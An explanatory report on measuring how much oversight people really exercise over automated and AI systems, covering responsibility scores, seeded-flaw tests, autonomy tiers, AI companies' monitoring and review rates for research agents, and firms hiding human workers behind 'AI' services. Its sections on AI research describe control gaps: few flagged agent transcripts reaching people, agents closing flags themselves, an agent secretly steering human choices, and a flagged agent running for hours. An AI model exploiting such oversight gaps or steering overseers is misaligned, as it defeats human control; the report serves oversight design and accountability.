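H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

The entropy of a decision with two possible outcomes is 1 bit when both are equally likely and 0 when one is certain. The responsibility score is 0 if the automation's output fully determines the outcome and 1 if the output provides no information about it.

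Suppose software recommends paying 500 refund claims and refusing another 500, and a clerk reverses 2% of the recommendations in each direction. The clerk refuses ten of the claims that the software would have paid and pays ten that it would have refused, so the outcomes are still evenly split and H(Z) is 1 bit. Anyone who knows the recommendation can predict the outcome with 98% confidence. The remaining uncertainty is:

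H(Z | Y) = −0.02 log₂ 0.02 − 0.98 log₂ 0.98 ≈ 0.14 bits

The clerk's score is therefore about 0.14. This doesn't mean that the clerk decided 14% of the claims, since entropy rises steeply with the reversal rate when reversals are rare. If the clerk reversed 10% in each direction, the score would be 0.47.

The measure captures the clerk's influence, not the quality of the corrections. Twenty wise corrections and twenty random ones both score 0.14, because the calculation doesn't depend on which claims the clerk reversed. A clerk who decided every claim by tossing a coin would score 1. One who did the opposite of every recommendation would score 0, because the software's output would still predict every outcome. A careful clerk who checked every claim and found nothing wrong would also score 0.

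The choice of cases can greatly change the score. If an analyst includes only the 500 claims that the software proposed to refuse, the recommendation is always the same, so knowing it removes no uncertainty. The clerk's score then rises from 0.14 to 1, although the clerk's behaviour is unchanged. An analyst who studied only the mismatched claims in a system like PxDx would have the same problem if doctors overturned even a few denials.

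Douer and Meyer's main example is a weapon system that identifies targets and needs some human involvement before or during an attack. They find that a person's share of responsibility is often low even when the person performs major functions, and conclude that policies of keeping "humans in the loop" can be misleading. Their model treats a person who must authorize an attack the same as one who can only abort it, because both ultimately decide whether it goes ahead, so it leaves out whether the person has time to step in. It also assumes that the system's behaviour is stable over time and that any variation the automation can't explain comes from the human. Applied to a real payment log, it would count random cancellations caused by a network fault as part of the reviewing clerk's influence.

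### Seeded-flaw tests

Testing the quality of review requires cases with known answers. A seeded-flaw test supplies them by inserting known errors into the work and counting how many the reviewers catch. For an agent that proposes refunds, it could work like this:

1. The tester lists errors that would matter, such as a refund to the wrong account. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests replaying near misses as well as inventing failures.
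2. The tester writes proposals that contain these errors but otherwise look like the agent's usual work. A second person confirms that each is wrong and that the clerk's screen shows enough to reveal the problem.
3. The tester adds them to the ordinary queue at random, and rarely enough that the queue still looks normal.
4. If a clerk approves one, the software blocks it before any money moves.
5. The tester divides the number caught by the number inserted to get the catch rate, and separately counts the sound proposals that clerks rejected. Without that second count, a clerk who rejected everything would look perfect.

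The catch rate can distinguish the two invented operations that had the same 2% override rate. In each, the reviewer rejected 20 real errors. Dividing 20 by the catch rate gives an estimate of the total number of errors. If the careful reviewer catches every seeded flaw, the system probably made about 20 errors. If the inattentive reviewer catches a tenth of them, the system probably made about 200 errors, and about 180 went through. This works only if the seeded flaws are as hard to spot as the real ones, and an operator that wants a flattering result can seed obvious mistakes.

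The test also needs many proposals. If clerks catch 20 of 50 seeded flaws, the catch rate is 40%, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. If only one proposal in 100 contains a seeded flaw, even that precision requires 5,000 proposals.

Airports have used the method for decades. Threat image projection software in X-ray machines adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. After the screener responds, the machine shows that the threat was artificial. Real bombs are too rare for an airport to work out a screener's catch rate from them.

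Clinical laboratories do something similar in proficiency testing. An outside body sends samples to many laboratories and compares their results with the expected values. US rules require staff to handle these samples the same way as patients' samples, but staff can often recognise them because they arrive separately. Blind schemes avoid this by disguising the test samples as ordinary patients' samples, which takes more work to organise.

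### When reviewers suspect a test

One objection to testing reviewers with seeded flaws is that people check more carefully when they think someone is testing them. The extra care may also be justified, because seeding flaws makes errors more common.

*Counting the Bandages* (2026) shows how this could affect a reviewer's effort, although it tested AI reviewers, not people. The reviewer checked financial summaries that another AI had drafted. Its instructions counted each figure it looked up as three minutes and each error it missed as ten hours. Checking a whole summary took 27 minutes of lookups, so it was worthwhile only if the error rate was above 27/600, or 4.5%. When told the true error rate, the reviewer checked more as the rate rose, though it didn't follow the break-even rule exactly.

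If reviewers check more carefully when they see more errors, a test can create the diligence it is supposed to measure. Suppose 2% of an agent's drafts contain errors and a tester adds flaws to another 4%. A reviewer who notices the increase has good reason to check every draft during the test and to stop doing so afterward.

Permanent testing largely answers the objection that reviewers take extra care when they know they are being tested. Airport screeners know that any bag might contain an artificial threat, so suspicion is part of their ordinary job and the catch rate reflects how they normally work. The extra care also provides protection for as long as the testing continues. An auditor who visits for a week can't rely on this, but can compare approval times during the visit with those from earlier months. If the times double, the catch rate probably overstates how well the reviewers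 usually perform.

An operator can also test its reviewers without planting errors. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends reserving a proportion of decisions for people to make themselves, mainly to keep them engaged and maintain their skills. If the operator chose these cases at random and hid the AI's recommendation, the results would also show what its staff decide on their own, much as the pathologists' first estimates did.

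### Approvals and autonomy tiers in finance

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes making the quality of approvals part of a system's autonomy rating. It describes a standard document that would state how independently an agent works, where it operates, what it may do and what controls contain it. The draft defines five tiers of autonomy.

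| Tier | What the agent does | The person's part |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | Reads or suggests only | Performs the task |
| T1 | Helps with individual actions | Starts each action |
| T2 | Carries out a task with several steps | Approves every material action |
| T3 | Handles the whole task within set limits | Steps in when the agent asks for help |
| T4 | Acts within set limits without approval at the time | Learns of problems afterwards |

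Hsu and colleagues give the example of a loan agent that checks an applicant's credit and income, fills in the application and pauses before each change to the bank's records. With an attentive loan officer, it is a T2 system. If the logs show that the officer consistently approves by reflex, the profile classifies it as T3, even though its code is unchanged. Pro forma approval therefore raises the system's effective autonomy level.

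An institution would support a T2 claim with approval times, edit and rejection rates, evidence of what reviewers could see, and a sample of their work to assess its quality. Hsu and colleagues also recommend "habituation testing", a form of seeded-flaw test in which the system blocks the planted actions before they take effect. They want testers to set the minimum acceptable results before testing starts. That choice can decide which tier a system gets, as with the threshold in Feng and colleagues' assisted evaluation.

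T3 may still be too generous a label for the loan agent. A proper T3 system detects when it is uncertain and hands over to a person, but a T2 system may not do this, because its designers expected someone to check every step. It may also lack the tested safe state that T4 requires for failures. Hsu and colleagues accept that a well-designed T4 system can be safer than a T3 system with an unreliable human fallback. The same reasoning suggests that a T2 system with an inattentive approver could be riskier than either.

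The profile can have one of three levels of assurance. At Level 1 the institution describes its own system, at Level 2 it runs its own tests, and at Level 3 an independent assessor runs the tests. According to Hsu and colleagues, the autonomy rating depends on the institution's operating evidence even at Level 3, because only approval logs from the actual deployment can show whether approvals are substantive or reflexive.

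## How AI companies measure the human share of their own research

The companies that build the most capable AI models also use them for AI research, and several now publish figures on how much of that work people still do. The human share depends heavily on which part of the work they measure. At Anthropic, Claude writes more than 90% of the code and human safety reviewers read at most about one in a million records of what its agents do, but people still decide which models to release.

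Pistillo and colleagues, whose November 2026 report comes from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, use "Handoff" to mean the delegation of a company's AI research and development to AI agents. They divide it into three components:

- execution, such as writing research code, filtering training data and supplying the feedback that models learn from
- review, which covers both watching agents for harmful behaviour and checking the quality of their plans and results
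- decision-making, which combines direction-setting with authorization

Under this definition, Handoff is complete only when agents develop their own successors and people play no part in any of the three components. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) had used a narrower definition, in which people hand over "significant decision-making power". Anthropic's code figure wouldn't count as Handoff under the May definition, because a person may have decided what the code should do. It does count under the November definition, so anyone who says that Handoff is moving fast should say which component they mean.

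Pistillo and colleagues draw on figures that Anthropic published in several places.

| Component | Anthropic's figure | Where Anthropic published it |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | Claude wrote more than 90% of the code merged into the company's codebase | Announcement of Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, November 2026 |
| Execution and smaller decisions | AI "leads" 26% of AI research work as of August 2026, up from under 1% in February | *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, September 2026 |
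| Review | About 50 transcripts a week reach human safety reviewers, out of roughly 100,000 flagged | The same page for the flags; *Risk Report: August 2026* for the human reviews |
| Authorization | People keep the major decisions to go ahead or stop | Responsible Scaling Policy, July 2026 |

### Code and research tasks

The share of code written by Claude is easy to collect but is a poor measure of what people did. One engineer might specify a program in detail and have Claude write it, while another might ask for a faster training run and accept whatever comes back. The code counts as Claude-written in both cases. The share is also already close to 100%, so it would barely rise if people delegated more.

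Measures of volume have a similar flaw. OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents for 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that one person reading full-time would need 3,500 to 4,500 years to read the text those agents generated. By volume, the human share of that project is practically zero, whatever part people played in choosing the problem and checking the answer.

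OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) compares working time instead. In mid-August the company's research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human work, and Pistillo and colleagues put the ratio at 5.7 by November. The later ratio would mean that AI does 85% of the labour (5.7 out of 6.7 days) only if an hour of an agent's time were worth the same as an hour of a researcher's, and nobody has shown that it is.

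Anthropic's 26% figure comes closer to measuring how people and AI divide the work. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic gathered about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude examined how each kind of task was done and how much AI contributed. A separate Claude model then assigned an automation level on Epoch AI's scale from AL0 to AL5.

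The 26% of the work that AI "leads" is at AL4, so people still supervise it. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none of the areas measured had reached AL5.

The number warrants caution because Claude models assessed Claude's own contribution, so a misjudgment about what counts as leading could affect every category. The sources also overrepresent work that leaves a written record. If two researchers decide over lunch to abandon a project, the decision may never appear in Slack.

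The jump from under 1% to 26% in six months may also look more abrupt than the actual change in people's work. Suppose 25 tasks in every 100 were just below the boundary between AL3 and AL4 in February. A modest improvement in the model could have moved all of them to AL4, adding 25 points to the share even though people's work on each task had changed only slightly. Publishing the share at every level for both months would show whether this happened.

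### How few records reach a safety reviewer

Anthropic uses two AI systems to monitor its agents, according to IT之家. One checks actions before they take effect and blocked about 0.002% of more than a billion agent decisions in August. The other reads transcripts of finished work and flags roughly 100,000 a week, and the 50 or so with the highest priority go to a person.

Anthropic doesn't publish the total number of transcripts, but it does say that the second system flags one or two in every thousand. Pistillo and colleagues use this to work out the rate of human review:

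Transcripts per week = 100,000 / (0.001 to 0.002) = 50 million to 100 million

Human review rate = 50 / (50 million to 100 million) = 0.00005% to 0.0001%

A safety reviewer therefore reads one transcript in every one to two million, or one in 2,000 of those flagged. Pistillo and colleagues' headline figure is a much more cautious "less than 0.01%", which also covers OpenAI. OpenAI's disclosures imply that its monitors escalated between 0.001% and 0.01% of agents' coding sessions for review.

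The rate depends on what counts as a transcript. Anthropic says that about 30,000 agents are doing research and engineering at once. If each produces one transcript at a time, 50 to 100 million transcripts a week would average only three to six minutes each. A project that kept agents busy for a day could easily produce 200 transcripts. If all projects were that size and the 50 reviewed transcripts came from different ones, a safety reviewer would look at some part of 0.01% to 0.02% of projects. This is still very few, but about 200 times the published rate.

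The calculation covers only dedicated safety review on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. The 50 don't include an engineer who reads an agent's code before merging it, or a researcher who checks an agent's analysis and sends it back.

Some evidence suggests that people still do a good deal of the work of reviewing Claude's output. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review became the company's bottleneck as Claude produced more code, which could hardly happen if people had stopped reviewing it. Pistillo and colleagues also quote an Anthropic finding that Claude sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for human input. This is weaker evidence, because a session can wait for input without anyone checking its output.

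Because of this everyday checking, people see more than a millionth of what Anthropic's agents do, but engineers don't necessarily check the work carefully. In the documentation for an earlier model, Anthropic warned that "teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand".

### Three companies, three denominators

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published their own figures. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October, agents completed without help 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks they were given. The rate varied widely by task. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the systems that serve models to users. According to an October 2026 report in Decrypt, Google DeepMind found that about 88% of its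 code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute.

| Company | Figure | Measured against | What people may still have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI leads 26% | Research tasks found in company records | Made the request, supervised, corrected and approved |
| OpenAI | Agents complete 46% unaided | Two-to-four-hour tasks that researchers gave to agents | Chose the task and used or rejected the result |
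| Google DeepMind | People steer or contribute to 88% | Code changes | Anything from one correction to most of the work |

These figures don't show that OpenAI has automated the most and Google DeepMind the least, even though they could be converted into human shares of 74% for Anthropic, 54% for OpenAI and 88% for Google DeepMind, because each company defines human involvement differently. For example, if an engineer asks an agent to fix a bug, corrects it once and approves the result, AI led the task by Anthropic's definition, the agent needed help by OpenAI's, and a human steered the change by Google DeepMind's. The same human work would make Anthropic look more automated and the other two less.

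The denominators differ just as much. OpenAI's excludes tasks that researchers kept for themselves. If researchers gave agents 30% of their two-to-four-hour tasks, agents would complete only about 14% of all such tasks unaided. The 54% of delegated tasks that agents didn't complete unaided can't all count as human work, because some may have failed.

Autonomy figures also depend on task length. In September OpenAI reported that, over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had needed at least one human intervention. It could have published a higher or lower autonomy figure by choosing a different range. Each company's figure is most useful for comparison with its own earlier figures, as long as its method stays the same.

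### The case for a common standard

Pistillo and colleagues argue for a common reporting standard largely because companies publish what they choose, when they choose and in their own units. The reports that accompany new models don't solve this problem, since each describes a single model and not how the company organises its research. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), similarly finds that the evidence depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies.

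Pistillo and colleagues want the US Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence to set up a task force to write the standard. Companies would report to the government in confidence, include the information in the safety reports that state laws and federal bills call for, or do both. The practical argument is that in an emergency, a government plan for containing a dangerous agent could fail if it relies on staff noticing the problem in research that agents run from start to finish.

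Their proposed measures cover only review and decision-making, because they believe execution is already close to fully handed over.

| What is measured | Measure | What companies would report |
|---|---|---|
| Review | Detection from end to end | Share of planted flaws that get past both AI monitors and human reviewers |
| Review | Time to review and patch | Total delay from an agent's action to a human fix |
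| Direction-setting | Automation levels | AL0 to AL5 for each category of task, with a flag for any line of research in which AI leads every task |
| Direction-setting | Resources | Computing power that agents can allocate to experiments themselves, and their access to training runs and evaluations |
| Authorization | Reserved decisions | A list of the decisions that only people may authorize |
| Authorization | Human judgment | Share of planted flawed proposals that people override |
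| Authorization | Failures of the limits | A description of any case in which an agent made a reserved decision anyway |

The detection measure needs tighter wording because it counts a planted flaw as missed only if neither the monitors nor a person identifies it. Suppose a tester plants 1,000 flaws. The monitors flag 950 and people find ten of the others, so the miss rate is 4%. If software then filters out 850 of the 950 flags before anyone reads them, the miss rate is still 4%, although people know about only 110 of the flaws. Companies should report how many flaws reached a person as well as how many the monitors flagged.

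Commercial secrecy is an obstacle to disclosing these measurements. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic let an outside evaluator study how far AI was speeding up its research, but redacted most of the evidence that the evaluator found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other AI developers move faster. Confidential reporting to a government would ease that concern, though the public would learn less.

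Companies don't seem to object to public reporting in principle. OpenAI says that it and its competitors should have to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors. Apollo Research may benefit from a standard, since it already tests AI monitors made by Anthropic and OpenAI and a standard would probably create more such work. That is a reason to examine its choice of measures closely, but it doesn't weaken the case for comparable figures.

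### From flag to human action

The proposed time measure is the sum of three delays: from the agent's action to the monitor's flag, from the flag to the start of human review, and from the start of review to a fix. In an incident OpenAI disclosed in September 2026, the monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. Stopping the run took another two and a half hours.

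In the urgent case OpenAI described, a person started the review within at most 18 minutes, but the agent kept running for up to two hours and 48 minutes. Nearly 90% of that time came after the review had started, so reporting only the time to review would have left it out. Anthropic reports that people almost always review a transcript within a week of its creation, and within a few days when a model is newly deployed. This figure isn't comparable with OpenAI's account because it covers routine reviews and measures only the time until a review takes place.

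Pistillo and colleagues suggest that a lengthening delay could alert governments to trouble. If an incident produced 5,000 flags and reviewers handled 50 a week, they would need 100 weeks to clear the backlog. However, Anthropic's reviewers currently receive about 50 transcripts that software has selected from 100,000, rather than working through a backlog. Another 5,000 flags would add only 5% to that week's 100,000, so the delay for the selected transcripts might not change.

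Whether the software selects the right 50 matters more. Anthropic "did not run extensive evaluations" of the summarising and human review that follow a flag, so there is little evidence either way. A company could shorten its average delay by letting agents close flags themselves, so Pistillo and colleagues want those cases reported separately.

### Decisions reserved for people

People appear to have kept most of the authority over major decisions. OpenAI says its staff set research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to "scale, pause, or deploy systems". For example, after a security incident involving its agents in July 2026, the company paused one type of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

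OpenAI also reports that high-level planning makes up a minimal fraction of the text its agents produce. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because an agent could cancel a training run with one line of text.

It is less clear which decisions companies are committed to reserving for humans. Pistillo and colleagues suggest several, including approving a costly training run, deploying a model inside or outside the company, and weakening the oversight of agents. Anthropic told investors in November that it was considering "human review and approval of certain decisions" but didn't specify which ones. Epoch AI's list of research tasks doesn't resolve this either, because it includes committing large amounts of computing power to a project but omits decisions to relax the monitoring of agents.

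The three proposed measures of authorization correspond roughly to different readings of autonomy: a list of reserved decisions to declared autonomy, a record of breaches to observed autonomy, and a test with flawed proposals to effective autonomy. The test would be the most valuable. Pistillo and colleagues cite an Anthropic trial in which people chose, 86% of the time, the option that their AI agent had been secretly assigned to favour. How much the agent influenced them depends on how often they would have chosen that option without it. Even so, the result is a reason to doubt that a senior manager's signature always reflects the manager's own judgment.

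Such a test would be hard to run on the most important decisions because there are so few of them. If a tester planted ten flawed proposals in a year and executives rejected eight, the catch rate would be 80%, with a margin of error of about 25 percentage points. Companies could get more data by testing lower-level approvals, such as requests to scale up an experiment, but people may be more careful with a major release.

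### The forecast of complete delegation

The sources Pistillo and colleagues cite don't quite support their claim that frontier AI companies expect Handoff to be complete between 2027 and 2028. In one of them, a September report, OpenAI aims for an automated AI researcher by March 2028 but describes a system that "can work under human supervision". That would be incomplete Handoff by Pistillo and colleagues' definition.

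The other is a newsletter by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Enterprise DNA (2026), a vendor's account of his views, gives his estimate as a 60% chance of recursive self-improvement by 2028. This too is mainly a forecast of what AI will be able to do. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that a weaker form of recursive self-improvement could happen while people remain involved, so that form could arrive by 2028 without companies giving up their authority.

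Their economic argument is stronger. It relies on Amdahl's law, which describes how the slow part of a process limits the gain from speeding up the rest:

Overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time that the improvement affects, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. Suppose a research cycle takes 100 hours, and people spend 10 of them making decisions. If agents do the other 90 hours of work ten times faster, the cycle takes 19 hours and the overall speed-up is about 5.3. People's decisions now take up 53% of the cycle, up from 10%, so removing them would save more than half of the remaining time.

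The race between AI companies may be getting faster. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) uses METR's assessment to argue that Anthropic has already passed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration". The threshold is progress in capabilities, plausibly because of AI, at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much. In November, Anthropic said only that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

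Faster research doesn't require people to give up the final decisions, though. In the invented example, the company gets its fivefold speed-up while people still make every decision they made before. It could also shorten the ten hours by giving decision-makers better summaries, but this might lead them to rubber-stamp proposals.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* states that recursive self-improvement hasn't arrived and isn't inevitable. In a passage that Pistillo and colleagues quote, it describes a project in which agents designed every experiment and setting the direction was "the only meaningful role a human played". Delegation within a project can therefore already extend to all of the experiment design.

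The published figures make it likely that AI will take over most of the remaining execution and routine review by 2028. They are much weaker evidence about authorization, because a company can require human approval however capable its agents become. Further growth in the 26% wouldn't settle whether AI will take over authorization too. A company letting an agent approve a large training run or release a model, with no person able to block the decision, would be much better evidence for the forecast.

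## Human workers behind services sold as automated

The AI companies' figures count human work in incompatible ways, but none of these companies hides that people do some of it. Other businesses have sold a service as automated while workers they didn't mention did part or all of the job. The product's logs may not help identify these cases, because an entry such as "order completed" looks the same whether a person or software completed the order. Evidence of the workers then has to come from elsewhere, such as the company's payments to contractors and the time each job takes.

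### Four arrangements and the records they leave

In the simplest arrangement, a person does the whole task while the customer sees only an app. In others, software does most of the work, and a person takes over the cases it can't handle or checks the results afterwards. A person may also control a robot's movements from a distance, which engineers call teleoperation.

| Arrangement | Where it shows up | What else could explain the record |
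|---|---|---|
| A person does the whole task | Contractor invoices that rise in step with orders; completion times that lengthen when orders surge | Computing costs and delays can rise with orders too |
| A person handles what the software can't | Completion times in two clusters, such as a few seconds and several minutes; staff on shift whenever the service is open | Some retailers' websites are slow |
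| A person checks afterwards | Payroll for reviewers; corrections or refunds that arrive hours after the sale | The same staff may label training data |
| A person operates a robot | About one operator on shift for each robot in use; robots that stop when the connection drops | The operator may be watching without steering, and some autonomous robots also need a connection |

Staffing provides a quick test of an automation claim. Suppose an invented checkout app completes 60,000 orders a month and claims that software handles 95% of them unaided. People would then handle 3,000 orders, which is 150 hours of work at three minutes each. Keeping one person on duty day and night takes about 730 hours a month, so an invoice for 730 hours would fit the claim. An invoice for 4,000 hours would not, because:

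Most orders people could have completed = paid hours × 60 / minutes per order = 4,000 × 60 / 3 = 80,000

The contractors had more than enough time to complete every order by hand. This gives only an upper limit on how much of the work they did, since they may have spent the hours waiting or labelling data, but the operator would have to explain what they were doing.

Invoices have become less reliable evidence of human work, because the person a company paid may have passed the job to a machine. *AI and the new Mechanical Turk* (2026), a Straits Times column by Sarah O'Connor, describes online workers who now use chatbots or AI agents to complete tasks that their clients believe a person is doing.

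### Nate's automation rate

Nate was a US shopping app that offered to complete a purchase on any retailer's website with one tap. In April 2025 federal prosecutors and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US financial markets, brought separate fraud cases against its founder, Albert Saniger. He has pleaded not guilty, and their claims about how the app worked are still allegations.

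According to the SEC's *Complaint* (2025), Saniger raised over $42 million while telling investors that AI completed the purchases. When an investor asked in February 2020 how often a person had to get involved, Saniger replied that automation succeeded 93% to 97% of the time, and more than 99% of the time for Nate's target customers. The SEC alleges that people were completing virtually all the orders by hand.

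The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges in *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* that Nate's automation rate was "effectively zero" and that Saniger used hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call centre. It also alleges that Nate had a dashboard showing the automation rate, but that Saniger restricted access to it and told some employees the data was a trade secret. If so, the company had already measured how much of the work people did, and investors could have learned this from the dashboard.

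The zero figure doesn't apply to Nate's whole history. The SEC says that from the autumn of 2021, simple bots completed a significant portion of the orders without manual work. These bots could buy only from websites they had been specifically trained on, so for that period the complaint is more about how Nate automated purchases than whether it did.

The alleged demonstrations show why trying a service may not reveal whether it is automated. An investor's employee successfully bought something through the app. The SEC alleges that Saniger had engineers standing by during demonstrations, and gave them potential investors' email addresses so that workers could complete those people's later orders promptly. The successful purchase therefore showed that the service could buy the item, but not whether a person or software had done it. Timing the order might have revealed more, since Saniger had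 told one investor that orders took ten seconds on average, but giving investors' orders priority would have shortened the delays. An order from an unfamiliar account during a busy hour would have been a better test.

After a news report questioned Nate's technology in June 2022, Saniger allegedly said that the company used people only for payment risk, data labelling, training and certain "edge cases". Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test* (2026), a client alert from a law firm that defends companies in such investigations, quotes this answer from the government's account. In that account, Saniger acknowledged using human workers but described them as a fallback, while the authorities allege that they did the whole task. Determining which description is correct requires counting how many orders people completed.

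Nate shut down in January 2023. MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025) reports that Saniger pleaded not guilty in December 2025 and that the court released him on a $250,000 bond. According to Quinn Emanuel, both cases were still at an early stage in June 2026, with motions in the criminal case due in September and a conference set for 5 November. The firm considers it the first case about AI claims to head towards trial instead of a settlement.

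### Presto's 95% "non-intervention" rate

Presto Automation sold Presto Voice, a system that took orders at drive-through restaurants. The SEC's *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025) contains findings, not just allegations, but they come from a settlement in which Presto neither admitted nor denied them, so no court has tested the evidence.

Presto used three versions of the technology, and people's share of the work differed between them.

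| Version | When Presto used it | Orders that needed an off-site worker |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed from another company, Hi Auto | From November 2021 | Some; the order gives no rate |
| Presto's original version | From September 2022 | 100% |
| Presto's more advanced version, on trial at a few locations | June 2023 to at least December 2023 | About 70% |

In the original version, the AI could not process any order without human help. Software turned the customer's speech into text. A worker, often in the Philippines or India, read the text and entered the order, and software then read the confirmation aloud.

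Presto nevertheless told investors that its system eliminated human order-taking and had a "non-intervention" rate above 95%. It counted only interventions by restaurant staff. If staff stepped in on five of 100 orders and off-site workers entered all 100, the rate would be 95% by Presto's definition, but zero if it counted any human intervention, as most investors would have assumed it did. The unreviewed share has the same boundary problem. Even by Presto's definition, the average rate across all restaurants was 85%, according to a December 2023 company filing.

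One executive warned in January 2023 that Presto was telling investors about "95%+ accuracy" when people processed all the orders. A year earlier, another had written that accuracy was not a major concern with humans in the loop. High accuracy can therefore be a sign of hidden workers, especially if competing products make frequent mistakes.

Presto corrected its account in stages after learning of the investigation. In October 2023 it disclosed that off-site workers entered and corrected orders, but gave no rate. In November it said "over 70%" of orders needed these workers. In December it explained that the 70% applied only to the few trial locations, and that the rate was 100% at most others. If the trial locations had taken a tenth of all orders, the overall rate would have been 97%.

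The SEC found that Presto did not know in detail how much human work the version licensed from Hi Auto required, and that it repeated Hi Auto's performance figures without verifying them. An operator can misstate how much of its work people do because those people work for a supplier.

The SEC ordered Presto to stop violating the law but imposed no fine, after considering the company's cooperation and poor finances. Presto's shares had already left the Nasdaq. *Presto Automation Transitions to Presto Phoenix* (Mira, 2025) reports that a group led by the investment firm Remus Capital bought Presto's assets in December 2024, invested $18 million, and kept the staff and the voice product under the name Presto Phoenix.

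### What the enforcement cases punish

Nate and Presto belong to a series of SEC cases about "AI washing", or exaggerated claims about using AI. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid $225,000 and $175,000 to settle charges that they had advertised AI abilities they didn't have. Neither admitted the SEC's findings. The former head of the advertising company Kubient pleaded guilty and was sentenced to a year and a day in prison. The law firm Quinn Emanuel argues that the SEC is applying old law to a new industry, and compares these cases to Theranos, a blood-testing company that ran most samples on modified commercial machines while promoting its own analyser.

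These laws punish false or misleading statements to investors, but they don't limit how many people may work behind a product or set a standard way to count them. Enforcing them has still produced some of the best evidence available, because investigators can obtain internal messages and staffing details that outsiders lack. That evidence usually arrives late. The SEC's order on Presto, for example, came more than three years after the first misleading statements.

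### Seven hundred reviews per 1,000 sales

Just Walk Out is Amazon's system for shops without checkouts. Cameras and shelf sensors track what each shopper takes, and Amazon charges the shopper after they leave. The Information, a technology news site, reported in May 2023 that more than 1,000 people were working on the system as of mid-2022. Retail Insight Network quotes the reporter as finding that it needed about 700 human reviews per 1,000 sales, against an internal target of 20 to 50.

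The report went viral only in April 2024, when Amazon was removing the system from its US grocery stores. By then many people online believed that workers in India watched shoppers live and added up their purchases. The Information itself cited the episode as an example of how online media distort a story.

Amazon (2024) said it was untrue that its Just Walk Out system relied on "human reviewers watching from afar". It said that staff annotated shopping data to improve the software, and that algorithms generated the receipts. Dilip Kumar, one of the system's inventors, told Fortune that staff had tagged "a significant portion" of early transactions in the larger stores, but not while the system was producing receipts (Del Rey, 2024). He said that people also checked a small share of receipts, particularly when the software had low confidence in what a shopper had taken. Kumar wouldn't disclose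 the share, but said that 700 "sounds high".

The Information and Amazon may be counting different things. Suppose that for every 1,000 sales, workers check 50 visits before the receipts go out (operating labour) and label another 650 afterwards to train the software (training labour). There would then be 700 human reviews per 1,000 sales, as The Information reported, and Amazon could still fairly claim that 95% of receipts went out automatically. Several workers might also review the same difficult visit, so 700 reviews per 1,000 sales could mean that people reviewed fewer than 700 of those sales.

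The reported facts don't show whether the real split was similar. *Amazon Rethinks Cashier-Free Stores*, a summary of the affair, says the workers labelled video and reviewed cases where the system had failed. Kumar also conceded more than Amazon did in its written statement, since by Kumar's account some customers' receipts depended on a person.

The hours staff work could settle what share of shopping sessions they check. VendingMarketWatch's *What Amazon's store closures may signal for unattended retail* reports that the system handled 17.7 million sessions in a recent year. If a check takes five minutes, which is only a guess, checking 2% to 5% of the sessions would occupy 15 to 37 full-time workers, and checking 70% would occupy more than 500. Amazon could therefore support its position by publishing the hours staff spend on receipts separately from the hours they spend on labelling.

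Amazon has since decided to close its own Go and Fresh stores, where it had developed and used Just Walk Out, but it still sells the system to others. By 2026 the system was running in over 360 third-party locations in five countries, according to Amazon, and in the break rooms of more than 40 of Amazon's North American warehouses. The retreat from groceries is weak evidence about the workers' role, because Kumar attributed it to shoppers on big trips wanting to see a running total. He also acknowledged that smart shopping carts cost less.

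### What happened at Builder.ai

Builder.ai, a London company that offered to build apps with the help of AI, became another popular example of hidden workers. It had raised more than $450 million from investors including Microsoft, but entered insolvency in May 2025 after a lender seized much of its cash and the company sharply reduced its earlier revenue figures. A claim then spread online that 700 engineers in India had been pretending to be its AI assistant, Natasha.

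The evidence for that claim is poor. Gergely Orosz, who writes the software newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer, interviewed former employees in 2025 and concluded that it was false. They told him that a small team had built real AI tools, while a much larger group of outside developers wrote customers' apps. Builder.ai had described its service as a combination of software and human developers, so employing those developers was not in itself a deception.

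Better evidence supports the narrower complaint that the company exaggerated what its software did. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2019, when the company was called Engineer.ai, that human engineers did most of the work it credited to AI. Neither account gives an automation rate, so the division of work remains unknown. The insolvency doesn't help establish it, since a company can misreport its sales whether people or machines write its code.

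### Assistants that openly pass tasks to people

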